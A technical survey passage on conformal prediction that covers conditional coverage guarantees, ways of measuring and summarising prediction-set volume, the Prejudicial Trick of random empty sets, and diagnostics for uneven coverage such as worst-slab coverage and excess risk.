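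Vovk also measured how much guaranteed conditional coverage enlarges prediction sets on 4,601 emails, where each set contains "spam", "email", both or neither. He grouped messages by true label and set a target miss rate of 5%. Over eight random splits with 999 calibration messages each, sets built with a single threshold excluded the true label for 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam. With a separate threshold for each label, these miss rates were 5.1% and 5.2%. The share of messages whose set contained both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%, while empty sets became rarer.

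Lei and Wasserman formed groups by dividing the range of the input into bins. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and ten bins, prediction sets based on a single ranking of all examples covered the outcome too often for small inputs and too rarely for large ones. Ranking within bins gave the desired coverage throughout, but the total area was larger. Narrower bins bring the guarantee closer to conditional coverage but leave fewer examples in each, so making the bins too narrow leads to the 23% figure for nine examples.

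Gibbs, Cherian and Candès replaced groups with reweightings. They use the condition from Kiyani and colleagues that f(X) times the coverage error averages to zero for every f in a chosen class. For a non-negative f, this means that coverage would still be 1−α in a population where each input x is f(x) times as common, up to a constant. A taxi company could choose an f that increases with the hour of the evening, and the guarantee would then hold for a city with more late rides. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, report that when the class consists of linear combinations of finitely many functions, coverage under each non-negative reweighting in the class is at least 1−α in finite samples, for any distribution. If the functions are indicators of groups, the groups may overlap. For richer classes, such as all functions with bounded slope, the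 guarantee is only approximate and includes an error term. The method uses the calibration data to fit the threshold as a function of the input, so each added function uses up data, much as each added group does.

### Guarantees for most inputs

Another way to weaken the requirement is to allow some inputs to have poor coverage but limit how many. Marginal coverage already does this to some extent. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applied Markov's inequality to the conditional miss rate and obtained, for any distribution,

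P( p(X) ≥ 1 − α/δ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is now the share of inputs that may fall short. At a 90% target, no more than half of the inputs can have a miss rate of 20% or higher, and no more than a third can have 30% or higher. The first limit is attainable: in the two-group example, a single disc size for all inputs covered the noisy half only 80% of the time. For δ at or below α the bound is zero or negative, so it says nothing about the worst tenth of inputs, and for this reason it does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

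Colombo also derived a bound from Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance of the conditional coverage p(X). If that variance is as large as marginal coverage allows, the bound is never tighter than Markov's wherever either is informative, but it becomes useful when conditional coverage varies little. For example, if the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 74% or more. Markov's inequality guarantees only 50% or more for the same share of inputs.

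Lee and Ren strengthen the guarantee by controlling the L^k norm of the miss rate over inputs, which is the k-th root of its average k-th power. This norm gives high miss rates more weight than a plain average does. They apply it to locally averaged miss rates because the impossibility theorem applies to control at individual inputs. The local averages can, for example, use weights that decline with distance from a given input. The resulting guarantee is exact in finite samples and holds for any distribution. If the L² norm is at most 10%, at most a quarter of the local miss rates can be 20% or higher, and at most a ninth can be 30% or higher.

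The increase in volume is easy to compute for the two-group example when the distribution is known. The smallest sets with 90% marginal coverage miss 2% of answers in the easy group and 18% in the noisy one, so the L² norm is 12.8%. The smallest sets with a norm of 10% miss 4.5% and 13.4%. Their mean area is 66.6, about halfway between 60.8 for the sets with 90% marginal coverage and 72.3 for sets with even coverage. The extra area makes coverage more even and also raises its average to 91.1%. In Lee and Ren's experiments, their method gave sets of similar size to ordinary conformal sets when those already had nearly even coverage.

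### Guarantees under smoothness

The impossibility proof uses an altered distribution that changes abruptly at the edge of a tiny region. Assuming that similar inputs have similar answer distributions rules out such a change and lets an analyst learn about one input from its neighbours. Lei and Wasserman used this assumption to obtain asymptotic conditional coverage, which means that the largest shortfall of p(x) below 1−α, over all inputs, tends to zero as the sample grows. Their method ranks answers by estimated density within input bins that shrink as the sample grows. They assume that the inputs fill a cube, with a density bounded above and away from zero. They also assume that the conditional density is smooth in the answer, changes at a limited rate with the input, and is neither too flat nor too steep near the edge of the highest density region.

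Under these conditions, the sets also converge to the highest density regions, so in the limit there is no excess volume at all. The volume of the mismatch between the two shrinks at the rate

(log n / n)^(β/(β(m+2)+1)),

where m is the number of input variables and β measures the smoothness of the density in the answer. Lei and Wasserman proved that no method can have a faster rate over the whole class of such distributions. For β = 1 the exponent is 1/(m+3). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the mismatch then takes 16 times as much data with one input variable and about 8,000 times as much with ten. The result also gives no coverage figure for a particular sample, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution. If the smoothness assumptions fail, the coverage within bins and the marginal coverage still hold.

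*A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) bounds the conditional coverage error at a given sample size instead of in the limit. The bound has three parts, which come from estimating the score, from having a finite number of calibration examples, and from the difference between the threshold used and the one the input would need. More data reduces the first two, but the third can persist, as it does in the gap between day and night rides.

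A method can reduce this third part by choosing a score whose distribution is nearly the same at every input, or by letting the threshold vary with the input, for example by giving nearby calibration examples more weight. Min and colleagues show that centring the weights on the new input generally breaks the exact marginal guarantee, but centring them on a random point near it preserves the guarantee.

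For vector-valued outputs, He and Yang (2026, *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*) bound the conditional coverage error at each input for regions that must jointly contain the next several values of a time series. The bounds require regularity conditions and allow for dependence over time. Local weighting works poorly with many input variables, so He and Yang computed the weights from a few selected variables in their applications to wind power and bicycle hire. The coverage result in those applications is conditional only on the selected variables.

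### Does impossibility make the goal pointless?

Conditional coverage is still worth pursuing despite the theorem, which concerns only a guarantee that must hold for all distributions. A method without that guarantee can have excellent conditional coverage on the data at hand. For example, when the noise is the same at every input and the model predicts its centre correctly, the plain distance score gives the same coverage at every input. With two outputs, round Gaussian noise and 999 calibration examples, that coverage is exactly 90%, averaged over calibration sets, and the discs are only 0.2% larger than the smallest possible. This is consistent with the theorem because the same procedure would have very poor conditional coverage under another distribution.

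The same reasoning would rule out ordinary regression. Lei and Wasserman point out that no useful distribution-free confidence bands exist for the regression function, the average answer at each input. Statisticians still estimate regression functions, under smoothness assumptions they consider reasonable for the problem. Vovk similarly recommended, based on his own theorem, aiming for approximate and asymptotic conditional coverage when there is enough data.

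By the theorem, no method can guarantee conditional coverage at every input with useful sets unless it assumes something about the data. Anyone relying on coverage at a single input has to judge whether that assumption is plausible there. Blood pressure probably changes gradually with age, so data from patients aged 50 help predict the blood pressure of a patient aged 51. The assumption is less plausible for taxi trips, because passengers picked up at two exits of the same station, only 100 metres apart, may be heading for different parts of the city.

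## How volume is measured, and how a smaller number can mislead

The volumes compared so far came from exact formulas, and nearly all the comparisons used the mean. In a benchmark on real data, the researcher has to compute each prediction set's volume, which may have no exact formula, and then reduce thousands of volumes to one number. Both steps can change which method appears to produce the smallest sets.

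### Computing the volume of one set

A box with half-widths h₁, …, h_d has volume 2ᵈ × h₁ × … × h_d. An ellipsoid {y : (y − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − m) ≤ q}, with centre m, covariance matrix Σ and score threshold q, has volume

[π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] × q^(d/2) × √det Σ.

For taxi errors with standard deviations of 3 km and 1 km, √det Σ is 3 and q is 4.61 at 90% coverage, so the area is π × 4.61 × 3 = 43.4 km². The volume formula must use the same matrix as the score. In *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, Meyer and Xu (2026) add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to the estimated covariance when defining the rescaled distance. The volume then depends on det(Σ + λI), and leaving out λ would understate it.

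The volume of a union of simple shapes is harder to measure because the pieces overlap, so adding up their volumes gives too large a total. In *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, Rousseau and Messoudi (2026) build sets from up to 2ᵈ overlapping boxes for d outputs, or 65,536 for 16 outputs. On their datasets with 12 or more outputs, discarding redundant boxes left fewer than one in a thousand on average.

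For other shapes, volume is usually estimated by Monte Carlo. One draws M points uniformly from a box that contains the whole set, then multiplies the box's volume by the share of points that land in the set. If the set fills a share f of the box, the relative standard error is √((1−f)/(fM)). If the box spans only the observed outputs, the estimate misses any part of the set outside it, and even a set with infinite volume gets a finite estimate.

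With many outputs, f becomes tiny. A ball fills 79% of the smallest square around it in two dimensions, but only 0.25% of the smallest cube in ten. The remedy is to draw points from a density g concentrated where the set is, and average 1/g(y) over all draws, counting zero for points outside the set. The expected value of this average is exactly the volume if g is positive everywhere on the set. The base model's density is a natural choice for g, and it need not be accurate. But if g is extremely small on part of the set, draws rarely land there and the estimate is usually too low.

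The table compares the two approaches for the 90% ball of a round Gaussian, with 10,000 draws. In the last column, g is the Gaussian itself.

| Outputs | Expected hits, uniform draws from the cube | Relative error, uniform draws | Relative error, Gaussian draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,854 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 25 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 0.04 | over 500% | 2.2% |

With 16 outputs, uniform sampling returns an estimate of zero about 96% of the time.

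Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Volume Optimal Transport for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, use a related formula to train a method that minimises volume. They learn a map from a reference ball to the prediction set and average how much the map stretches space at N random points in the ball. Their bound on the sampling error shrinks like 1/√N and grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs, apart from logarithmic factors. Error in the learned map adds to this sampling error.

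### From many volumes to one number

The earlier example has two equally common groups, whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The sets with the smallest mean area cover the first group 98% of the time and the second 82% of the time. Other summaries of the same areas lead to a different conclusion.

| Coverage of the two groups | 90% and 90% | 96% and 84% | 98% and 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
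| Areas | 14.5 and 130.2 | 20.2 and 103.6 | 24.6 and 97.0 |
| Mean area | 72.3 | 61.9 | 60.8 |
| Mean root area | 7.61 | 7.34 | 7.40 |
| Geometric mean area | 43.4 | 45.8 | 48.8 |

For the even sets, the square roots of the areas are 3.80 and 11.41, with a mean of 7.61. For the uneven 98% and 82% sets, they are 4.96 and 9.85, with a mean of 7.40. The uneven sets are 16% smaller by mean area but only 3% smaller by mean root area. The geometric mean of the areas is √(14.5 × 130.2) = 43.4 for the even sets and √(24.6 × 97.0) = 48.8 for the uneven ones, so by this measure the uneven sets are 12% larger.

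Each summary has its own best division of coverage between the groups. Mean area is smallest at 98% and 82%, mean root area at about 96% and 84%, and the geometric mean at exactly 90% in both. The geometric mean depends on the average logarithm of the area, and the logarithm of 2πσ² ln(1/(1−c)) splits into a part that depends only on the noise and a part that depends only on the coverage c. Noise therefore does not affect how much an extra point of coverage adds to the log area, and moving coverage away from the noisy group does not reduce the average. As a result, the global density threshold has no advantage in this example when a paper compares methods by average log volume.

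The disagreement between mean volume and mean root volume grows with the number of outputs. For ten outputs and the same two noise levels, the volume-minimising sets have a mean volume 58% lower than the even sets, but a mean root volume about 6% higher.

The median can favor either the even or the uneven sets, depending on which group is more common in the test data. If slightly more than half of the test inputs come from the easy group, the median area is 14.5 for the even sets and 24.6 for the uneven ones. If slightly more than half come from the noisy group, the medians are 130.2 and 97.0. When the groups are equally common, which comparison the reader sees depends on chance. Taking the root or logarithm of the median volume gives the median root or log volume, so within one dataset all three rank methods identically. With means, the three rankings can differ.

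Papers on multivariate methods use most of these summaries. Zhang and colleagues report median volume in simulations and median root volume on real data. Rousseau and Messoudi report the base-10 logarithm of volume, averaged over 20 random splits, and average each method's rank over 29 datasets. Braun and colleagues divide root volumes by the smallest that any method achieved.

Root volume is easy to picture. On one of Rousseau and Messoudi's datasets with 16 outputs, log volume was 59.82 for a plain hypercube and 56.51 for their main method. The hypercube's volume is therefore about 2,000 times larger. Its root volume is 61% larger, which corresponds to intervals 61% wider on a typical output.

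### Units, scaling and averages over datasets

Replacing the outputs y by Ay for some invertible matrix A, as when converting kilometres to miles, multiplies the volume of every set by |det A|. On a single dataset, this doesn't change the ratio between two methods' mean, median or geometric mean volumes, the methods' ranks, or the difference between their log volumes.

These comparisons hold after a conversion only if the sets transform along with the outputs. Ellipsoids based on an estimated covariance do, and so do boxes with a separate width for each output if the conversion only rescales each output separately, but balls and cubes do not. In the taxi example, a square built on the largest error has an area of about 97 km². If the analyst records the north-south error in metres and the east-west error in kilometres, the north-south values become so large that they alone determine the threshold,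 which is 1,645. The set then extends 1,645 metres north and south but 1,645 kilometres east and west, with an area of more than 10,000 km².

On a dataset of house sales with two outputs, Rousseau and Messoudi's hypercube had a log volume of 11.17, while boxes with a separate width for each output had 5.22, which makes the hypercube almost 900,000 times larger. Most of that difference would disappear if the analyst first divided each output by its standard deviation, so it reflects preprocessing more than the method.

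Averages over datasets depend on units even when each prediction set transforms correctly. The log volumes in the same benchmark run from −1.64 to almost 60, so one dataset would almost entirely determine the mean raw volume, and changing the units could change which dataset that is. Mean root volume has the same problem, but less severely. Ranks, ratios to another method on the same dataset, and differences in log volume avoid this problem, but each has its own weakness.

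Mean ranks don't reflect how much the volumes differ. On the taxi data, all seven methods in Rousseau and Messoudi's benchmark had log volumes of −1.63 or −1.64. This is a difference of about 2% in volume, but it counts as much toward the mean rank as a factor of 900,000. Mean ranks also depend on which methods are included. Four of the seven were versions of Rousseau and Messoudi's own method, so another method that narrowly loses to all four drops four places.

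The average ratio between two methods' volumes depends on which method is in the denominator. In the two-group example, the uneven areas are 1.70 and 0.74 times the even ones, so on average the uneven sets look 22% larger. If the ratios are reversed, the even areas are 0.59 and 1.34 times the uneven ones, and the even sets look only 3% smaller. Dividing by the smallest method on each dataset, as Braun and colleagues do, removes the units, but one unusually small result then raises the ratios of all other methods on that dataset. Geometric means of ratios avoid the problem, since swapping numerator and denominator just inverts the result.

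A similar issue arises within a single dataset when the natural unit varies with the input. For example, an error in a predicted house price can be measured in dollars or as a percentage of the prediction. In the two-group example, if the analyst measures errors in multiples of each group's own standard deviation, the even sets have an area of 14.5 in both groups, while the uneven ones have areas of 24.6 and 10.8, with a mean of 17.7. The uneven sets are now 22% larger on average, although they were 16% smaller in the original units. Calling sets "smallest on average" therefore assumes that a unit of area matters equally at every input.

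### Degenerate outputs, empty sets and a few huge sets

Volume is a product of interval widths, so one very narrow interval can dominate it. If a model predicts one output almost perfectly and a method cuts that output's interval width from 0.01 to 0.001, the volume falls tenfold even though the other intervals stay the same. An interval of zero width makes the volume zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

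Perfect predictions can also lower coverage. On a dataset of births with four outputs, Rousseau and Messoudi found that a random forest predicted one output exactly for more than 80% of the calibration examples. One version of their method scales each output by the 80% quantile of its errors. The scale for this output was therefore zero, which violates an assumption of their theory, and coverage fell to 78.9% against a 90% target. When they used the 90% quantile instead, coverage was 90.5%.

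Empty sets lower the mean volume but are useless to anyone who receives one. In the earlier example with a rare noisy group, the minimum-volume solution returned the empty set for 5% of inputs. Compared with even coverage, it cut the mean area by 45% but raised the median by 28%, because the sets for the other inputs had to grow from 14.5 to 18.5. Its geometric mean was zero, as it would be with even one empty set. These numbers are informative only alongside the share of empty sets.

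A few very large sets can determine the mean volume. With 16 outputs, doubling a set's width in every output multiplies its volume by 65,536. If one test input in a thousand has a set twice as wide as the others, that set accounts for more than 98% of the mean. One set with infinite volume makes the mean infinite. The median barely changes in either case, so a reader who sees only the median cannot tell that such sets exist.

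Taking the median volume within each test set does not protect against a data split on which the method fails throughout. Zhang and colleagues compared methods over 100 random splits of a dataset with 16 outputs. A rival method that minimises volume over a family of norm-based shapes had a median root volume that averaged 4.27 across splits, against 2.03 for a standard conformal baseline. Its standard error was 0.62, which implies a standard deviation across splits of about 6, so a few splits with enormous sets probably produced most of the average. On another dataset, the same method had the smallest root volume, 1.286 against 1.309, but its standard error of 0.062 was larger than the difference.

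### The Prejudicial Trick

A method can lower its average set size without improving its predictions by returning empty sets at random. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, call this the Prejudicial Trick and present it as a warning. They illustrate it with two doctors, Alice and Bob, who estimate how long patients take to recover. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient 0 to 4 years. Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients 0 to 5 years and the rest 0 to 0 years. Bob's coverage is 0.75 × 80% = 60%, the same as Alice's, but his average interval is 3.75 years long and hers is 4.

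In general, the trick takes any conformal method and a probability p between 1−α and 1. With probability p it returns the method's set at the higher coverage level (1−α)/p. Otherwise it returns the empty set, or in regression the single predicted value. Overall coverage is p × (1−α)/p = 1−α. If G(u) is the method's average length at coverage u, the trick shortens the average when

p × G((1−α)/p) < G(1−α).

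Equivalently, length per unit of coverage, G(u)/u, must be lower at some coverage level above the target than at the target itself. For Alice, this ratio is 4/0.6 = 6.67 years at 60% coverage and 5/0.8 = 6.25 years at 80%. If G has a slope at the target, a slope less than G(1−α)/(1−α) is enough. When the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, the condition fails at every target and for every p, and the trick always makes the average longer.

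Min and colleagues tested the trick on ten regression datasets at a 90% coverage target, with p = 0.95. To create errors that satisfy the condition, they added a bias of 5 to 20 units so that the errors were no longer centred on zero. They added it to the labels according to the main text, but to the network's predictions according to the appendix. Coverage stayed at about 90%, and the average interval became shorter on nine of the ten datasets. The largest reductions were about 5%, and one was negligible, from 20.81 to 20.80. On the tenth dataset the intervals became slightly longer. The trick shortened the intervals on all ten datasets when the bias was four times as large, and also when they replaced the single-point intervals with very small ones.

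The bias explains these results. On the bike-sharing data, the bias was 10 and the ordinary intervals were 20.46 long, or 10.23 on each side of the prediction. Nearly all of that length is needed just to reach the true values, so raising the coverage from 90% to 94.7% adds little. With p = 0.95, the trick cannot reduce the average length by more than 5%, because the wider sets are at least as long as the original ones. Correcting the bias would shorten the intervals far more. The experiment therefore shows that the trick can improve the usual metrics, but not how often it would do so for a well-fitted model.

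The trick can also make coverage look more even. On one of the medical-expenditure datasets, it raised the coverage of the worst-covered group from 75.5% to 81.8%. As p approaches 1−α, the trick becomes nearly the same as the data-free procedure that returns either the whole space or the empty set, and every input has almost exactly the target coverage.

### Why the trick fails for true highest density regions

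If the original sets have coverage u at input x for every level u, the trick has coverage p × (1−α)/p = 1−α at x, because the random choice does not depend on x. It therefore preserves conditional coverage given the input. But the patient sees the interval and can tell whether it is empty. An empty set has zero coverage, and a nonempty set has coverage (1−α)/p. With a 90% target and p = 0.95, nonempty sets have 94.7% coverage, so neither kind of set has the advertised 90%.

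The trick cannot reduce the volume of true highest density regions. Let V(c) be the volume of the smallest set with coverage c at a given input, and let u = (1−α)/p, so that 1−α = p × u + (1−p) × 0. Since V is convex and V(0) = 0,

V(1−α) ≤ p V(u) + (1−p) V(0) = p V(u),

and the right-hand side is the trick's average volume. This holds at each input, so it also holds on average. For two outputs with round Gaussian noise and σ = 1, a 90% target and p = 0.95, the average area rises from 14.5 to 17.6.

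So if the trick makes a method's sets smaller, those sets were not highest density regions, and a better choice of answers could do at least as well without randomness. Alice's interval, for example, leaves out the fifth year, which contains 20% of recoveries, while the first four years average 15% each. If recoveries are spread evenly over the first four years, the interval from 1⅓ to 5 years also covers 60% of patients. It is 3.67 years long, shorter than Bob's average, and every patient gets the same answer.

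To detect random variation of this kind, Min and colleagues propose interval stability. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. It is the variance of the set's size when the algorithm runs repeatedly on the same input with the same calibration data, averaged over inputs:

E_X[ Var( |C(X)| given X and the calibration data ) ].

A deterministic method scores zero. The trick scores p(1−p) times the average squared length of the wider intervals, which for Bob is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.7 square years. Min and colleagues report far lower values in their experiments than this formula gives. On the bike-sharing data, the formula gives about 20 at the published interval lengths, but they report 0.58. The published values therefore show that the variation exists, but they don't reliably show how large it is.

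A positive value does not prove that a method's sets are small because of the trick. Min and colleagues also retrained a method that scales its intervals with an estimate of the local noise. On one dataset, its value was 1.41, compared with 1.23 for the trick. Methods that build their sets from random samples also vary from run to run.

An interval stability of zero does not rule out the problem either. A taxi company could return the empty set whenever the last two digits of the pick-up time, in milliseconds, are below 05. The same trip would then always get the same set, so interval stability would be zero, but the average size would be the same as if the company chose at random. The global density threshold also returns its empty sets deterministically. Size-stratified coverage, which is coverage measured separately for sets of different sizes, reveals all of these cases because empty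 sets have zero coverage.

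## How conditional coverage is estimated, and what each diagnostic misses

An analyst can compute the volume of a prediction set at a single input, but not its coverage there, because each test input comes with only one true answer. Let Z = 1 if the set contains that answer and Z = 0 otherwise. The conditional coverage p(x) is the probability that Z = 1 at input x. When inputs are continuous, no other test example has exactly the same x, so every estimate of p(x) has to use values of Z from other inputs. The diagnostics differ mainly in which inputs they pool.

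If the true coverage is 90%, the share of covered answers among n test examples has a standard error of 0.3/√n, which is 3 percentage points for 100 examples and 1 point for 900. Larger pools reduce this noise but mix inputs whose coverage may differ. Researchers check the diagnostics on simulated data, where they know the distribution of the answer and can compute the coverage p(x) exactly.

### Coverage in groups of similar inputs

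The coverage gap divides the test inputs into K groups and averages the coverage errors:

CovGap = (1/K) Σ_g |C_g − (1−α)|,

where C_g is the share of covered answers in group g. The groups usually come from k-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby inputs. Braun and colleagues also define a version that weights each group by its share of the test examples. This weighted version estimates the coverage deviation, and it converges to the true value if p(x) varies smoothly and the clusters shrink while the number of examples in each grows.

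The coverage gap works well when the groups match the cause of the uneven coverage. In the taxi example with 95% coverage by day and 70% by night, grouping by time of day gives a weighted gap of 8 points, which is the true coverage deviation. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) applies the same idea to predictions of Alzheimer's progression, using patient subgroups fixed in advance. With one threshold for everyone, coverage fell in subgroups whose prediction errors had heavier tails than the population's.

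The coverage gap misses differences in coverage within a cluster. If every cluster contained easy and noisy inputs in equal numbers, sets that covered 98% of the easy cases and 82% of the noisy ones would average 90% in every cluster and have a coverage gap of zero. This can easily happen when there are many input variables and only one affects the noise, because k-means treats them all alike.

Sampling noise causes the opposite error, creating apparent gaps where coverage is even. Under perfect conditional coverage, the expected gap is about 0.8 times the standard error of a group's coverage, or 2.4 points for clusters of 100 examples. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) therefore recommends hundreds of examples per group. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) reports the difference between the highest and lowest coverage among ten clusters,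 each with about 750 test examples. Even at that size, this difference would average about 3.4 points under perfect conditional coverage, because it compares the two most extreme of ten noisy estimates.

Dheur and colleagues use squared errors. Their CEC-X, the coverage error conditional on X, is

CEC-X = Σ_j w_j (C_j − (1−α))²,

where w_j is the share of test inputs in cluster j. (Their printed formula lacks the weights, apparently through a slip in notation.) They form the clusters on separate validation data. CEC-X has the same blind spot as the coverage gap but gives more weight to large errors.

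Their second measure, CEC-V, uses the same formula but groups inputs by the base model's uncertainty. For each input, the analyst draws random answers from the model, computes the model's density at each, and sorts the logarithms of these densities into a list. K-means then clusters the lists instead of the inputs, so the number of input variables no longer matters. If the model correctly assigns a standard deviation of 1 to one group and 3 to the other, CEC-V separates the groups and gives 0.0064 for sets with 98% and 82% coverage. If the model wrongly assigns a standard deviation of 2 to every input, the lists differ only by chance and the clusters mix the two groups. CEC-V is then close to zero, even though the resulting equal-sized discs cover almost 100% of one group and 80% of the other.

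### Searching for the worst slice

Worst-slab coverage (WSC) requires no groups chosen in advance. *Knowing what you know* (2020) introduced it as a search over slabs, the regions between two parallel planes in input space:

WSC = min over v, a, b of the coverage among test inputs with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b.

Here v is a direction, and each slab must contain at least a fraction δ of the test inputs. Searching along one direction is fast, so analysts typically try about 1,000 random directions and keep the lowest coverage.

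WSC can detect noise that rises steadily with some combination of inputs, even if nobody suspected that combination, but it can miss failures in regions that don't form a slab. In a simulation by Braun and colleagues, the answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 in ten narrow, evenly spaced strips of one feature, which together contain a fifth of the inputs, and 0.5 elsewhere. Equal-length intervals with 90% marginal coverage cover about 57% of answers inside the strips and 98% outside. Any slab across that feature with at least a tenth of the inputs also includes some space between strips, so its true coverage is never below 84.5%.

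A larger problem in practice is that the minimum of many noisy estimates is biased downward. With 1,500 test examples and δ = 10%, the smallest slabs hold 150 examples, and their coverage estimates have a standard error of 2.4 points. If there were 1,000 independent slabs of this size, all with 90% true coverage, the lowest estimate would average about 82%. Real slabs overlap, but the search evaluates far more than 1,000 of them. Braun and colleagues confirmed the bias by simulating outcomes independent of the inputs, so that true coverage was the same for every input. The estimated WSC still fell as they added features.

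Dheur and colleagues find the worst slab on one half of the test set and measure its coverage on the other half, with δ = 20%. If coverage is even, this estimate equals the target on average. But the slab chosen on the first half may have looked bad only by chance, so on average the estimate is higher than the coverage of the true worst slab. *TabReliBench* (2026), which uses the same two-step procedure, leaves WSC undefined when the chosen slab contains no examples from the second half.

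WSC also rises if a method enlarges all its sets. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, therefore use the absolute difference between WSC and marginal coverage. Contrary to what they write, a uniform increase in interval length can change this difference, because intervals long enough to cover everything reduce it to zero.

### Coverage and the size of the set

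Size-stratified coverage, from *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), groups test examples by the size of their prediction sets. The usual summary is the size-stratified coverage violation,

SSCV = max_j |C_j − (1−α)|,

where C_j is the coverage among sets in size range j. If a deterministic method has exact conditional coverage, its coverage is also exact in every size range, because size depends only on the input. *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this implication, which does not hold in reverse.

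In the two-group example, where the sets have 98% and 82% coverage, grouping by set size separates the two groups perfectly and gives a violation of 8 points. Grouping by size also detects the empty sets of the Prejudicial Trick, which diagnostics based only on the inputs miss.

Size-stratified coverage cannot detect uneven coverage when all sets have the same volume, as with the single disc for both groups. Many multivariate methods produce such sets because they compute one region and shift it to each point prediction. Examples are the kernel score of Meyer and Xu and the basic version of the optimal transport method of Zhang and colleagues.

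The result also depends on the choice of size ranges. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) uses ranges of 0–1, 2–3, 4–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000 labels, and warns that other divisions give inconsistent results. Volumes have no natural ranges, since they are continuous and depend on units. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) requires at least 30 test examples in each size range. At 90% coverage, the standard error with 30 examples is still 5.5 percentage points, and taking the maximum over several ranges selects the largest errors.

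Feldman and colleagues avoid ranges by measuring the statistical dependence between size and coverage. They prove that if an interval has exact conditional coverage, its length L is independent of the outcome Z. Their simpler measure is the absolute Pearson correlation,

|Cov(L, Z)| / √(Var(L) Var(Z)).

For sets with 98% and 82% coverage in two equally common groups, this correlation is 0.08/0.3 = 0.27. It measures only linear dependence, so it is zero if three equally common groups have set areas of 20, 60 and 100 and coverages of 85%, 100% and 85%.

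Their other measure is the square root of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC compares the joint distribution of L and Z with the distribution they would have if independent, using kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two values are. With suitable kernels, it is zero only when L and Z are independent, so with enough data it detects the pattern that the correlation misses. Neither measure can detect uneven coverage among sets of equal size. Both also require the volume of every set, which can take a lot of computation to estimate.

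Feldman and colleagues also add these measures to the training loss of their interval model. In a simulation with a 90% target, this raised coverage from 80% to 86% in the majority group and from 68% to 83% in the minority group. When a method is trained on a diagnostic, a good value on it is weak evidence that coverage is even, so the analyst needs a different diagnostic.

Grouping test points by their true answer gives a misleading picture of conditional coverage. If the answer is standard Gaussian at every input, the interval between its 5% and 95% quantiles has perfect conditional coverage at the 90% level, but a group of answers outside that interval would have zero coverage.

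### Predicting which answers the set will cover

Braun and colleagues treat the estimation of conditional coverage as a classification problem, where a classifier predicts from the input whether the set will cover its answer. If coverage is 1−α at every input, the inputs contain no information about whether a set will cover its answer, and the best prediction is 1−α everywhere. If a classifier predicts better than this constant does, coverage is uneven or wrong on average.

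To measure "better", they use a proper loss ℓ(q, z), which penalises a predicted probability q when the outcome is z and has the lowest expected value when q is the true probability. Let R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Z)] be the average loss, or risk, of a classifier h. The excess risk of the target coverage is then

ERT = R(1−α) − R(p),

the reduction in risk from replacing the constant with the true conditional coverage.

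Squared loss gives the simplest case. At an input with coverage p, the expected squared error of a prediction q is

E[(q − Z)²] = (q − p)² + p(1−p).

Subtracting the value at q = p from the value at q = 1−α leaves (p − (1−α))². Averaged over inputs, this is the L₂ version. Two other losses give two further versions:

| Version | Loss ℓ(q, z) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | sgn(q − (1−α)) × (1−α − z) | Average of \|p(X) − (1−α)\|, the coverage deviation |
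| L₂-ERT | (q − z)² | Average of (p(X) − (1−α))² |
| KL-ERT | −log of the probability given to the outcome | Average Kullback–Leibler divergence of p(X) from 1−α |

For 98% and 82% coverage in equally common groups, the three values are 0.08, 0.0064 and 0.040.

With the L₁ loss, the classifier marks each test input as above or below the target coverage. The estimate adds Z − (1−α) for each input marked "above" and (1−α) − Z for each marked "below", then divides by the number of test examples. If the classifier puts every input on the correct side, it attains the full coverage deviation, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. The L₂ and KL versions are harder to estimate because they need accurate probabilities. Braun and colleagues therefore recommend L₁ as the default.

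Since p is unknown, the analyst trains a classifier h in its place and estimates R(1−α) − R(h). The true p has the lowest possible risk, so this difference can never exceed the true ERT. The classifier must not have seen the outcomes that test it. If it memorised every outcome, it would give an L₁-ERT of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 under perfectly even 90% coverage. Cross-validation prevents this:

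1. Divide the test set into k parts, for example five.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts to predict Z from the inputs.
3. Compute the loss of the constant minus the loss of the classifier on each example in the part left out.
4. Average these differences over all test examples.

The result is a lower bound only in expectation, although Braun and colleagues call it guaranteed. A particular estimate can exceed the true value by chance, or be negative. For L₁-ERT at a 90% target, the standard error is roughly 0.3/√m with m test examples, or 0.008 for m = 1,500. Even with a classifier that places every input correctly, a deviation of 0.02 reaches two standard errors only with about 900 test examples, and a deviation of 0.01 only with about 3,600.

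A positive L₁-ERT can also come from a threshold that is too high or too low everywhere. If the target is 90% but, by chance, the calibration data give a threshold with 92% coverage at every input, the true L₁-ERT is 0.02 even though coverage is uniform. Marginal coverage on the test set helps to distinguish this case from uneven coverage.

ERT can also be split into over-coverage and under-coverage. Raising every prediction h(x) below the target 1−α to the target leaves only the over-coverage part, and lowering every prediction above it to the target leaves only the under-coverage part. Braun and colleagues tested this on sets with 90% coverage at every input by setting the target to 80%. As expected, the over-coverage part was about 0.10 and the under-coverage part was about zero.

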